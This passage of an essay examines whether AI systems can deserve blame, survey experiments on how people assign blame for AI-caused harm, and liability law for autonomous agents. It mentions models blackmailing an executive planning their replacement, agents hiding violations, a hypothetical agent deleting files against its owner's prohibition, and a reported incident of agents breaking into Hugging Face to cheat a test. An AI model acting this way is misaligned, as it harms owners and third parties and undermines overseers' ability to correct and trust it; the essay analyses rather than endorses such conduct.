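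The last function of blame is managing relationships, which Altehenger and Menges take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Suppose an AI system replaces a butler, and its users train it to prioritize the staff rota over searching for bargains online. It does so for a long time, then starts prioritizing the bargains, and the faulty rotas cause quarrels and dismissals. The users stop relying on it and order another. Similarly, some donors might have given less to Greenpeace after one of its protesters parachuted into a football stadium in Munich and injured two spectators.

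Relationship management is the least convincing of these functions, because people also stop relying on a toaster that burns the bread. Protest is more convincing, although the comparison with slaveholders needs some support, since they were people who did wrong and nobody protests against a hurricane. The car resembles the slaveholders in having objectionable priorities, whereas a hurricane has no priorities at all. This also distinguishes two versions of the backup case. The coding error in version A expressed no priority, but in version C the agent knowingly put its savings target ahead of the owner's prohibition.

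Altehenger and Menges claim only that there is a "pro tanto" reason to blame such machines, one that other reasons may outweigh. They accept that blame is fully appropriate only if its target deserves it. But one important reason not to blame people who don't deserve it is that blame hurts them, and this reason doesn't apply to a machine that blame cannot hurt.

Another reason for restraint in blaming machines is that blame implies its target did wrong, which can mislead people even if it hurts nobody. If a widow always blames the car for her husband's death, for example, her children may never learn that he was drunk.

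### Holding a machine responsible

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Daniel Tigard (2021) also starts from human practice. He concentrates on how people hold others responsible, instead of trying to widen the idea of agency to include machines. He draws on the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker, who distinguish several senses of responsibility. We may attribute an action to someone's character, ask her to answer for it by giving her reasons, or hold her accountable by making demands and imposing sanctions if she fails to meet them.

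Tigard thinks people can hold machines responsible through mechanisms that work on many kinds of target, such as sanctions that shape later conduct. He admits that this falls short of the robust responsibility we ascribe to natural moral agents. Courts do something similar when they fine companies, even though a company is unlikely to respond with the right sort of feeling. He also accepts that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

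After the deletion in version C, the company could hold the agent accountable in this thin sense by withdrawing its access to shared storage until it passes a test. The company could also ask the agent for its reasons, but models' explanations often omit what influenced their behavior. Attributing the deletion to the agent's character is also difficult, because the company's instructions partly determine how the agent behaves.

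Tollon (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that in all three senses the right response to AI systems is the "objective attitude". The philosopher P. F. Strawson introduced this term in 1962 for regarding someone as a case to manage, treat or train, in contrast to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Withdrawing the agent's access would fit the objective attitude well, so Tollon and Tigard could recommend the same action, but they would still disagree about whether to call it holding the agent responsible.

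### The retribution gap

Someone who has suffered a serious wrong often wants more than a withdrawal of access. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argued in 2016 that robots will often leave this desire unsatisfied. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment.
2. As robots do more things, they will cause more harm.
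3. The robots will not deserve punishment, because they lack the necessary mental capacities. Their makers often won't deserve it either, or not enough to match the harm.
4. So people will want to punish someone, but there will be no fitting target.

To support the first step, Danaher cites evidence that all human societies punish, and that people will punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. In experiments, people mostly base punishments on what an offender deserves, and some do so after saying they favour deterrence.

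Danaher distinguishes this retribution gap from a gap in compensation, which insurance or strict liability can fill. A fund that had nothing to do with the deletion could pay for the owner's lost files, but it could not take the punishment on someone else's behalf. He also does not expect fines on companies to satisfy people. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer and were not satisfied with fines on the banks.

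Some of the general objections to responsibility gaps also apply to the third step, since a company may be at fault for taking an unreasonable risk. But Danaher thinks retribution requires intention, recklessness or at least gross negligence. If the company in the backup case was only ordinarily careless when it gave the agent access, it might owe the owner an apology and compensation without deserving punishment. A retribution gap can therefore exist even when somebody is clearly to blame.

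A strict retributivist may reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but still expects the frustrated desire to punish to cause trouble. People may punish a scapegoat, or lose trust in the courts and take the law into their own hands. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, similarly warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the legal treatment of AI falls short of what the public expects.

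Letting people punish the robot would be one way to fill the gap. Danaher recalls Basil Fawlty thrashing his broken-down car with a branch in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*. People might get the same relief from punishing a robot, but they would be fooling themselves about what it deserved. Manufacturers would also have a motive to build robots that attract blame.

Another way would be to make senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher points to the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese commander whom the Allies executed for war crimes his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. A rule that ensures someone is always punished may lead to punishing people who don't deserve it.

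It may be better to question the desire to punish. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) applies a debunking argument to the intuitions behind this desire, explaining where they come from in a way that gives us less reason to trust them. If people would want to punish someone whether or not anybody deserved it, the strength of their desire is no evidence that somebody does. Danaher himself sees an opportunity here for those who think punishment should aim at preventing harm.

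### Robots built to respond to blame

The article in The Gradient proposes closing the gap for future military robots that choose their own targets by making them fit for punishment. It argues that fixed rules won't be enough because people in war behave unpredictably, so the robots will have to learn from criticism. They would do this through "machine guilt", which corrects errors as human guilt does but without the pain.

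Suppose such a robot bombs surrendering soldiers, as in Sparrow's example, because another group recently faked a surrender and inflicted heavy losses on the robot's side. On this view, the robot would deserve blame because blame could mark the action as wrong and lead the robot to acknowledge the wrong and change.

The Gradient thus connects whether someone deserves blame with what blame does, while Altehenger and Menges keep the two separate. The connection is doubtful, because a human war criminal who will never admit fault does not deserve less blame than one who might. A defender of the article could reply that blame still marks his action as wrong. But then whether he deserves blame doesn't depend on whether he can learn from it, so the robot's ability to learn is weaker evidence that it deserves blame than the article suggests.

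A further problem with punishing robots is that they cannot suffer, which is why Sparrow rejected them as targets. The Gradient concedes that something that does not harm its target may not strictly be punishment, so it uses "punishment*" for destroying or disabling a robot to express condemnation. It then considers two reasons we might want the robot to suffer. If we make human offenders suffer because the pain of guilt reforms them, a robot that reforms without pain is an improvement. If we enjoy hurting wrongdoers, we should be suspicious of that desire. This leaves out the retributivist who takes no pleasure in a murderer's suffering but thinks justice requires it.

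The article also admits that engineers could build a robot that corrects itself as soon as someone tells it it has done wrong. People would then have no need to punish it, unless they wanted to keep a practice that looked like human punishment.

### Retraining, restriction and deletion

After version C, the developer could retrain the agent's model, and the company could restrict the agent's access or delete it. Any of these might be repair, deterrence or punishment, depending on the reason for it. We can often tell which by asking whether they would do the same after version A. The developer would certainly correct the faulty code in version A, and nobody would call that punishment. Retraining the model in version C is also repair if the aim is to stop further deletions. Restricting access protects other firms in both versions. Deleting the agent would be punishment in the full retributive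 sense only if the company did it because of what the agent had done, and would have done it even if the agent had since become perfectly safe.

Deterrence requires an agent that expects a penalty and changes its plans to avoid it. A language model may do this if its instructions mention the penalty, but the threat could also make its behavior worse. In Anthropic's experiment, many models blackmailed the executive who planned to replace them. An agent that only wants to avoid the penalty may also hide its violations rather than stop committing them.

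The difference between repair and punishment is clearer when a machine can be copied. Suppose the agent deleted the files on Friday, and the company destroys it but starts a copy saved on Thursday. Other firms are no safer than before, because the copy has the same priorities. The copy therefore needs repair, but it doesn't deserve punishment, because it hasn't deleted anything.

Now suppose the company had instead copied Friday's agent, including its notes, onto ten more machines. Perhaps all eleven agents deserve punishment for one deletion, or perhaps ten are innocent and have notes about something they did not do. A retributivist would have to decide which, and human cases offer little guidance. The developer can repair the model without deciding, by correcting it once and sending the new version to every machine. Copying also weakens deterrence. The threat of being deleted gives an agent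 whose only goal is its savings target little reason to change its behavior if ten others will go on pursuing that target.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch (2019) consider whether the criminal law should punish machines directly. They focus on cases where an AI does something that would be a crime for a person, such as buying illegal drugs, and nobody can identify a human criminal responsible. Courts already convict companies, and sometimes convict people without proof of fault. Abbott and Sarch use these precedents to build a coherent case that punishing AI could deter crime and express condemnation without punishing anyone beyond their culpability.

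They nevertheless reject the idea because it might be costly and would require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with wider civil liability. This seems right, at least about deterrence, because a fine would give a company the same reason to be careful as the risk of losing a valuable agent, without a trial of its software. The expressive benefit is also easy to overrate. Medieval courts executed pigs for murder and condemned a rooster for laying an egg, according to a note in The Gradient. Those verdicts expressed condemnation, but the animals could not have understood what they had done wrong.

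### The machine as scapegoat

Wasserziehr thinks it is dangerous to treat AI as responsible for what it produces, as some public figures have begun to do. He regards AI as a tool built by people with clear, often commercial interests, and thinks words such as "hallucinating" and "companion" make this easier to forget. He knows of no tradition of calling industrial machines "strong", although they lift far more than any person can.

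In version C, the company might announce that its agent ignored a clear prohibition, that it has deleted the agent, and that it is sorry. All of this could be true, but the announcement would leave out that the company gave the agent access without reading the developer's warnings. Blaming the agent does not reduce the blame the company deserves, but a journalist with limited space may write only about the rogue agent. A statute like California's can stop the company from using this excuse in court, but not in a press release.

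Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine may help the real culprit escape, and that this risk can outweigh the reason for blaming the machine. But they reply that sometimes there is no human culprit, or the culprit is out of reach when the victim needs support. If the robot waiter ignores a black customer, someone at the next table can object at once, while a letter to the manufacturer would come too late to comfort her. In Version C, by contrast, the owner finds an empty folder with no bystanders present, and she can telephone the company.

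She could also send the agent an angry message. It would probably apologise, as language models readily do. A clerk's apology has value because the clerk may be ashamed and will have to face the owner again. There is no good evidence that apologising is any hardship for the agent, and if it keeps no notes, the apology won't affect its next task. Her message still has a point if protest is for the protester's sake, but she could protest to someone who can do more about what happened.

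| What the owner wants | Blaming the agent | Complaining to the company |
|---|---|---|
| To prevent another deletion | Works only if the agent keeps notes or someone passes the message on | The company can withdraw access at once |
| To discuss what went wrong | The agent may give an unreliable account of its reasons | The company can release the log and explain its own decisions |
| To protest | Puts her objection on record | Does the same, and the company can admit fault |
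| To show others what she stands for | Works if others hear about it | Works if others hear about it |
| To change the relationship | She can refuse to deal with the agent | She can refuse to deal with the company |

If the company was careless, it is the better target for nearly all of these purposes. If it took every reasonable precaution, it would still owe her an explanation, but blaming it would be unfair. She could then say that the agent's action was unacceptable, and that no agent should put a savings target ahead of an owner's prohibition. This would be worth saying because the developer has to decide how the next version should behave and may not know that customers object. She could say this without resenting the agent or asking anyone to make it suffer.

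## Do people blame machines, and whom do they blame instead?

An owner who has just found an empty folder may not consider which complaint would do the most good. Psychologists have studied whom people blame when a machine plays a part in causing harm. They usually ask participants to read a short invented story and rate everyone in it, including the machine. Their results bear on Beavers's prediction that people would one day want to blame machines for deliberately causing harm.

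### An AI that robs a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on versions of one story. A man, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He says nothing about breaking the law. The AI considers various options, decides that hacking is the best, and breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank. The bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

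Participants rated Henry and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both fully, or neither. In the first experiment, 50 people gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Henry 45. They gave the AI 80 and Henry 42 for causing the loss, and thought the AI was better able to foresee it. About a quarter of their written explanations mentioned intention or foresight, and a fifth mentioned autonomy.

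In the story, as in version C of the backup case, a user sets a harmless goal and the machine picks a forbidden way to reach it. The second experiment, with about 160 people in three groups, varied how much the AI chose for itself.

| What the AI chose | Blame for the AI | Blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means, because Henry told it to hack the bank | 47 | 87 |
| The means | 74 | 50 |
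| The goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

In the last version, Henry only tells the AI about his political projects and his wish to raise money for a campaign. The AI works out that money would increase its own influence, so it robs the bank. Blame ratings for this power-seeking AI hardly differ from those for an AI that was trying to help its user.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants looked for whoever had acted knowingly, on purpose and without outside constraint. That was Henry in the first version and the AI in the other two. The choice of goal added almost nothing because the wrong lay in the hacking, which the AI had already chosen in the second version, and not in wanting money. This fits Hart and Honoré's principle that people pick out free, deliberate acts as causes, though here participants applied it to a machine.

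The groups were small, so the data are consistent with a real difference of ten points between the last two versions. Henry's 49 is also hard to explain, since he only talked about his plans. In the story, he gives his account during legal proceedings, which may have made him look guilty.

### Swapping the roles

In the third experiment, the AI gives the instruction and Henry does the hacking. The second and third experiments together provide blame ratings for both a person and an AI in each role.

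| Role | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Only asks the other for money | 50 | 26 |
| Hears only a request for money and decides to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

The person gets more blame than the AI in every row. The gap is largest when the person or AI simply obeys, probably because people assume Henry could have refused. Carro and Lagnado think participants saw the obedient AI as a tool under human control.

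These comparisons are less reliable than those within a single experiment, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two sets of participants separately. The swapped story is also stranger, since the AI in it wants the money to launch its own political campaign. But the gaps are between 20 and 40 points, and all are in the same direction.

### Adding a developer, or dividing the machine

The fourth experiment adds the AI's developer. In one version, Henry again asks only for money, then goes shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised. The developer had not tested the system's security properly. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Henry's at 36. Adding the developer lowered Henry's rating from 50 in the second experiment, even though the new story contains an extra reason to blame him. The AI's rating did not change significantly.

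In the other version, Henry orders the hacking. The developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways of attacking banks, and released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants gave Henry a blame rating of 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. So a developer who knew of the danger got no more blame than one who had failed to look for it. Henry's malice may have drawn some of the participants' attention away from the developer.

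Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results conflict with the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible even when an autonomous AI committed the crime. However, the developer was at fault in both versions. Matthias and Sparrow worried about makers who cannot fairly be called careless, and none of the five experiments includes such a maker.

The fifth experiment divides the AI into a language model, which plans, and a tool, which carries out the plan. When Henry asks only for money, the tool gets 79 for blame, the model 70 and Henry 28. Henry's rating is 22 points lower than when he makes the same request in a story that describes the AI as a single system. (The new story leaves out his political ambitions, but so did the first experiment, where he got 45.) A company might therefore attract less blame just by describing its product as several components.

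The tool's higher rating also complicates the explanation of the second experiment. The language model turned Henry's request into a plan to hack the bank, so participants would have blamed it most if they had considered only who chose the means. They seem to have also given some weight to who was closest to the harm.

### Jurors who may not blame the machine

Courts cannot find a machine at fault, so jurors who blame one have to put that blame elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where they put it, using 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree as mock jurors. The researchers taught them to find fault only if someone had failed to take reasonable care, the harm would not have happened without that failure, and the harm was foreseeable. Each juror judged two of four stories and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and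 the AI itself.

One of the stories is close to version B. An electronics shop and a restaurant share a server. The restaurant's owner gives an AI the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI finds the server full, assumes nobody needs the older order data, and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to the shop, which loses $100,000. The shop's owner had ignored two emails recommending a free backup.

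Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both their stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. One juror treated the AI rather like an employee acting alone, assigning it 65% of the fault for the deleted data because it had not checked with anybody first. Another gave it 35% but also considered who had set it up, adding that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings let it.

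Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three parties. Three jurors who had given identical first answers to a story about a leaked manuscript illustrate the possible results.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
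| Juror A's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Juror B divided it among the deployer, the user and the victim in proportion to the fault they already had. For example, the deployer had 40 of the remaining 85 points, so it received about 47% of the AI's share. Juror C gave the victim and the user much more than their proportional shares and left the deployer with less fault than before.

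Whether blame "leaked" from the AI to the user or the victim depends on what we think should have happened to the 15%. If the deployer should have taken all of it, both B and C let blame leak. By this standard there was leakage in 71 of the 97 cases in which a juror had given the AI some fault, or 73%. If it is acceptable to keep the other parties' proportions as they were, only C let blame leak, and the figure is 26 of 95 cases, or 27%. (Two cases drop out because the juror had given the AI 100%, which leaves no proportions to keep.)

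Both figures count cases, so 73% does not mean that 73% of the AI's blame moved to users and victims. The higher figure also depends on the view that a deployer should be liable for its AI as an employer is for an employee, which Nguyen and colleagues use as an illustration but do not endorse. The lower figure is better evidence that some jurors turned against the user or the victim, because simple arithmetic cannot explain juror C's answer. Even so, some jurors may just have changed their minds on a second reading. Every juror had to answer again without the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how often this happens.

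In their second answers about the server story, the jurors assigned an average of 41% of the fault to the shop's owner. They had reasons to blame him, since he had set up the shared account and never made a backup. People might also ask the owner in the backup case why she had no second copy.

The jurors generally assigned fault in line with their answers about whether each party contributed to the harm, ought to have prevented it and could have prevented it. When two parties had both contributed without meaning to, the one with more of the other points against it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. Shuffling each juror's percentages among the parties would have lowered this to 58%.

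Their answers were also fairly stable. In the last round, some jurors learned of legal rules under which a small change in fault can decide whether the victim gets any money. They changed their answers enough to alter that outcome in only 10 of 258 cases. One juror cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to get him compensated, and otherwise repeated the earlier reasons.

### Robots and cars

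People blamed machines in experiments long before there were AI agents. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which scored them wrongly in a scavenger hunt and so denied them a $20 prize they had won. In interviews, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), and some accused it of lying or cheating. The researchers concluded that participants held Robovie less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a machine, as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*.

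This experiment has an advantage over the written stories because the participants had met the robot and lost something themselves. But the 65% is a rough figure because it comes from only 40 students.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) uses stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. One driver steers while a second monitors and can take over, and either may be a person or a machine. In some stories, the first driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into the pedestrian. The second driver then got a rating of over 80 and the first about 20, whether the error was a person's or a machine's.

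The results changed when both drivers made a mistake, the first by heading for the pedestrian and the second by failing to step in. Participants then blamed the machine less than the person. A machine at the wheel received a blame rating of 57 when a person was monitoring it and 68 when another machine was. Participants considered the human and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference. The machine's rating is an average for the car and the company that made it, so it is weak evidence of how much participants blamed the car alone.

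Awad and colleagues see the same pattern in a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016, in which neither the driver nor the Autopilot system braked for a lorry. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but a later investigation found no evidence of this. A single crash cannot confirm the experimental results, but this one looks like a case of Elish's moral crumple zone.

Nguyen and colleagues cite a contrary result, a 2021 study by Matija Franklin, Awad and Lagnado in which participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones. They also report that in Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants attributed similar mental states and blame to a person, a group and a robot. Carro and Lagnado, however, cite the same experiment as evidence that people blame a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision. Both descriptions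 could be fair if the differences were small.

Danaher's retribution gap concerns the wish to punish, but Carro and Lagnado, Nguyen and colleagues, and Awad and colleagues did not ask whether participants wanted to punish the machine. Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked in 2023 who should pay for harm that machines cause. Nguyen and colleagues report that people held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more. This finding is about compensation, so it does not show whom, if anyone, people want to punish.

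### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from differences in what each experiment compared the machine with. In the bank story, the AI that decided to hack got 74, more than the Henry who only asked for money (50) but less than the Henry who decided to hack (94). The same score could therefore be used to claim that people blame AI more than humans or that they blame it less, depending on which Henry is the comparison. Awad and colleagues mostly compared a machine with the person sharing the car, who had made a mistake too.

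The stories also differ in how much the machine contributes to the harm. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' stories, an AI suggests a safe diet and warns people with kidney problems to see a doctor. A man with kidney problems ignores the warning, fasts on a friend's advice, and damages his kidneys. Jurors assigned that AI some fault in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with 37% for the AI that deleted the shop's data.

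Participants who read the bank story were told outright that the AI "took the initiative" and decided autonomously. They were therefore asked to accept that a machine can choose in the sense that matters for blame, which philosophers dispute. In the server story, the AI makes a wrong assumption, so jurors had less reason to think it had deliberately done wrong.

The form of the question also affects the answers. On separate scales, a participant can give the AI 78 without taking anything away from Henry. When the total must be 100%, every point given to the AI is taken from a person or a company, even though responsibility is not a fixed sum. Nguyen and colleagues also asked about fault in a legal sense, which requires jurors to imagine what reasonable care would mean for software. Their 36% is the share of people who gave the AI any fault at all, so we cannot compare it with an average rating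 of 78.

### From ratings to desert

These experiments support a modest form of Beavers's prediction. Many people will blame a machine when a researcher asks them to, and they blame it more when it chose the wrongful act than when it only followed an order. This is useful to anyone who must address a jury or explain an accident to the public. It also counts against any argument that assumes nobody would think of blaming a machine.

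This research is much weaker evidence that machines deserve blame. Time reported that human operators in another room were controlling Robovie, so 65% of the students blamed a robot under human control. They presumably did not know this, and their reaction may have been reasonable given what they believed. But it shows that people's readiness to blame a machine is no evidence that the machine can make its own choices. The fifth bank experiment gives another reason for caution, because Henry's blame rating depended on whether the AI was described as one system or two, which cannot change how much blame he deserves.

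Such findings matter more if our practices of blaming partly determine who is responsible. But those practices include the excuses people accept and the judgments they withdraw after an argument. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's first study read a short story and gave their reactions, and nobody challenged their answers, so the study covers only part of the practice.

It is also unclear what participants mean by "blame". Awad and colleagues asked about blame and about causal responsibility, found no significant difference between the answers, and combined them. Perhaps some participants blamed the car only as we blame a toaster for a fire, meaning that it was the cause. Carro and Lagnado's participants distinguished the two ideas to some extent. They gave the obedient AI 62 for causing the loss and 47 for blame, which is still high for a system that did what its user told it to do.

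Nguyen and colleagues found hardly any sign that jurors who attributed more of a mind to AI blamed it more, as we would expect if people blamed the AI because they thought it had a mind. The fault jurors gave the AI had a correlation of only 0.12 with their belief that AI systems can plan and control themselves, and 0.11 with their belief that these systems can feel pain and pleasure. Either correlation could be due to chance. However, jurors were rating the AI systems they use every day, and may have imagined the one in the story differently. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo that did find people blamed an AI more when they perceived a mind in it.

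Researchers could help separate these meanings with another version of the bank story, in which a coding error makes ordinary banking software send customers' money to the wrong accounts, as in version A of the backup case. If participants still gave the software 60 or 70 for blame, they would probably mean little more than that it caused the loss. If they gave it 10 but still gave 74 to the AI that decided to hack, they would be responding to the AI's decision. Researchers could then ask the same people whether they resent the AI, whether it owes the bank's customers an apology, and whether they would still blame it after learning that a person had typed all its commands.

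## Who answers in law when an autonomous machine does harm?

Courts in the United States, Canada and the European Union cannot order an AI agent to pay for harm, because it owns nothing and is not a legal person. A legal person, such as a human being or a company, can hold legal rights and owe legal duties of its own. The law firm Dickinson Wright points out in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that nobody can sue an agent, fine it or jail it. Anyone who has suffered a loss therefore needs a legal reason why some person or company should pay.

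In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its rules required him to ask before the flight. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02 in damages and fees. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot said.

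A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and a chatbot that misstates a refund policy is much simpler than an agent that chooses its own means. But *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on the subject, reported that no defendant had ever used the defence successfully.

### Carelessness and defective products

The owner of the lost backups could sue the company for negligence. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports a Washington panel at which Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, listed what such a claim generally requires. The defendant must have owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that failure must have caused the claimant an injury that the law recognises.

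All of this concerns the company's conduct. If the company gave the agent access to the shared storage system without reading the developer's warnings, the files' owner has a strong case, whether the agent deleted them because of a coding error or knowing she had forbidden it. She would probably lose if the company had read the warnings, tested the agent and given it no more power than the job needed.

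She could also sue the developer for selling a defective product, and in some forms of this claim she would not have to prove that anyone was careless. American courts have long been unsure whether software counts as a product, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. According to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*), a bill in Congress called the AI LEAD Act would remove the doubt by classifying AI systems as products.

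Product liability suits version A of the backup case well, because the owner's lawyer can point to the faulty line of code. Version C may have no faulty line, so the lawyer would have to argue that a safely designed agent stops when it reads an owner's prohibition. The developer would reply that no known training method guarantees this.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof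 excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive also deals with machines that change after sale. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but not if a software update under its control caused the defect. It also has a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence.

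None of this would help the owner in the backup case, because her firm is a company and only natural persons can claim under the directive. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes. A private customer who lost the only copies of her family photographs could claim if she could put a value on the loss. Businesses have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

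Contracts can change who finally pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Those terms do not stop the owner from suing the provider, because she never signed them, but they may stop the company from recovering its own losses from the provider afterwards.

### Why employers' liability does not apply

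If a human clerk had deleted the files to meet a savings target, the owner would not have to prove that the company was careless. An employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and instructed them with care. Lawyers call this doctrine respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer".

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains why the doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs does not cover AI agents. Weil wrote within days of OpenAI's admission in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. If an OpenAI employee had done the same to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable. But the doctrine requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, which is possible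 only for someone with a legal duty. AI systems are not employees and have no duties under tort law, so the agents committed no wrong for which the doctrine could make OpenAI liable.

Dickinson Wright describes the same legal position as bad news for companies. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A company therefore cannot avoid liability by claiming that its software acted on its own, as an employer sometimes can about an employee. But treating the software as a tool also removes the doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs even when the employers were careful. A careful company may then not be liable, just as a driver is not negligent merely because his well-maintained car suddenly loses a wheel.

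Weil also considers what would happen if AI systems had legal duties. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer throws someone out too roughly and breaks his arm, but not if the bouncer leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing the high score OpenAI had told them to get, so they resemble the rough bouncer, and OpenAI would probably be liable. The agent in version C also resembles the rough bouncer, because it was doing its job, though badly. But if an agent acted on a goal it had picked up in training that nobody had intended, it would resemble the jealous bouncer, and the developer would probably not be liable.

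It would be strange if this rule made a developer answer for an agent that pursued its assigned task too ruthlessly, but not for one with aims of its own, which may be more dangerous. The rule makes sense for human employees because they have private lives that their employers neither created nor control. A developer, however, trains the whole agent, including the parts it did not mean to produce.

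### The keeper of wild animals

Since OpenAI cannot be held liable as the models' employer, Hugging Face would have to prove negligence, which Weil expects to be difficult. It would first have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing an advanced model, when even developers cannot check whether a model has the aims they wanted. It would then have to prove, from evidence that OpenAI holds, that OpenAI fell short of that standard. OpenAI had written rules forbidding such conduct, trained its models to follow them, and isolated the test environment. The most obvious criticism is that it relaxed the models' safeguards, but the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them.

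Weil instead proposes strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. American law already applies it to some activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. It covers only harm that comes from the danger that sets the activity apart. The keeper of a tiger must pay if it mauls a neighbour, but a visitor who trips over the sleeping animal would still have to prove negligence. For advanced AI, this danger would be that a capable system pursues its goal by means nobody authorised.

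Evidence that came out later makes negligence look easier to prove than it did in July. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If he can prove this, ordinary negligence law may be enough for this incident. Weil's proposal is more useful where no such evidence exists, or where the developer did everything experts could have asked.

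The comparison with tigers also fits some systems better than others, since every tiger is dangerous but an agent that sorts invoices mostly is not. Weil limits his argument to frontier AI development, meaning the most capable systems. Bills in Rhode Island and New York, which he describes, handle ordinary uses more precisely. They would make the developer pay, however careful it was, when the AI's conduct would have been a legal wrong if a person had done it. This applies only if neither the user nor any firm that adapted the model intended the conduct or was careless about it.

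In version C, the owner would then sue the company if it had been careless and the developer if it had not. She would be compensated even if no person deserved blame. But a developer with an excellent safety record would also have to pay, and may charge more or withhold a useful product as a result. Defenders of strict liability usually reply that the developer profits from the risk and is better placed to reduce it than a stranger whose files are on the same server.

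Strict liability deters a developer only if it can pay the damages. Weil points out that agents might have attacked critical infrastructure and caused more damage than any developer is worth. He recommends compulsory insurance, starting when a developer first uses a model internally, because the Hugging Face attack happened before any release. For risks too large to insure, he suggests courts award punitive damages in smaller cases, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the developer took.

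Suppose a break-in costs its victim $2 million, but the same conduct had one chance in 10,000 of causing $500 billion in harm, of which the developer and its insurers could have paid only $100 billion. On the simplest version of Weil's idea, the court would add

$400 billion ÷ 10,000 = $40 million

to the $2 million in compensation. The arithmetic is easy, but a court would have great trouble finding out whether the chance was one in 10,000 or one in a million, and the second figure would reduce the punitive damages to $400,000. The panel that Keith reports discussed another model, the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance for nuclear accidents in the United States.

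### What California's statute forbids

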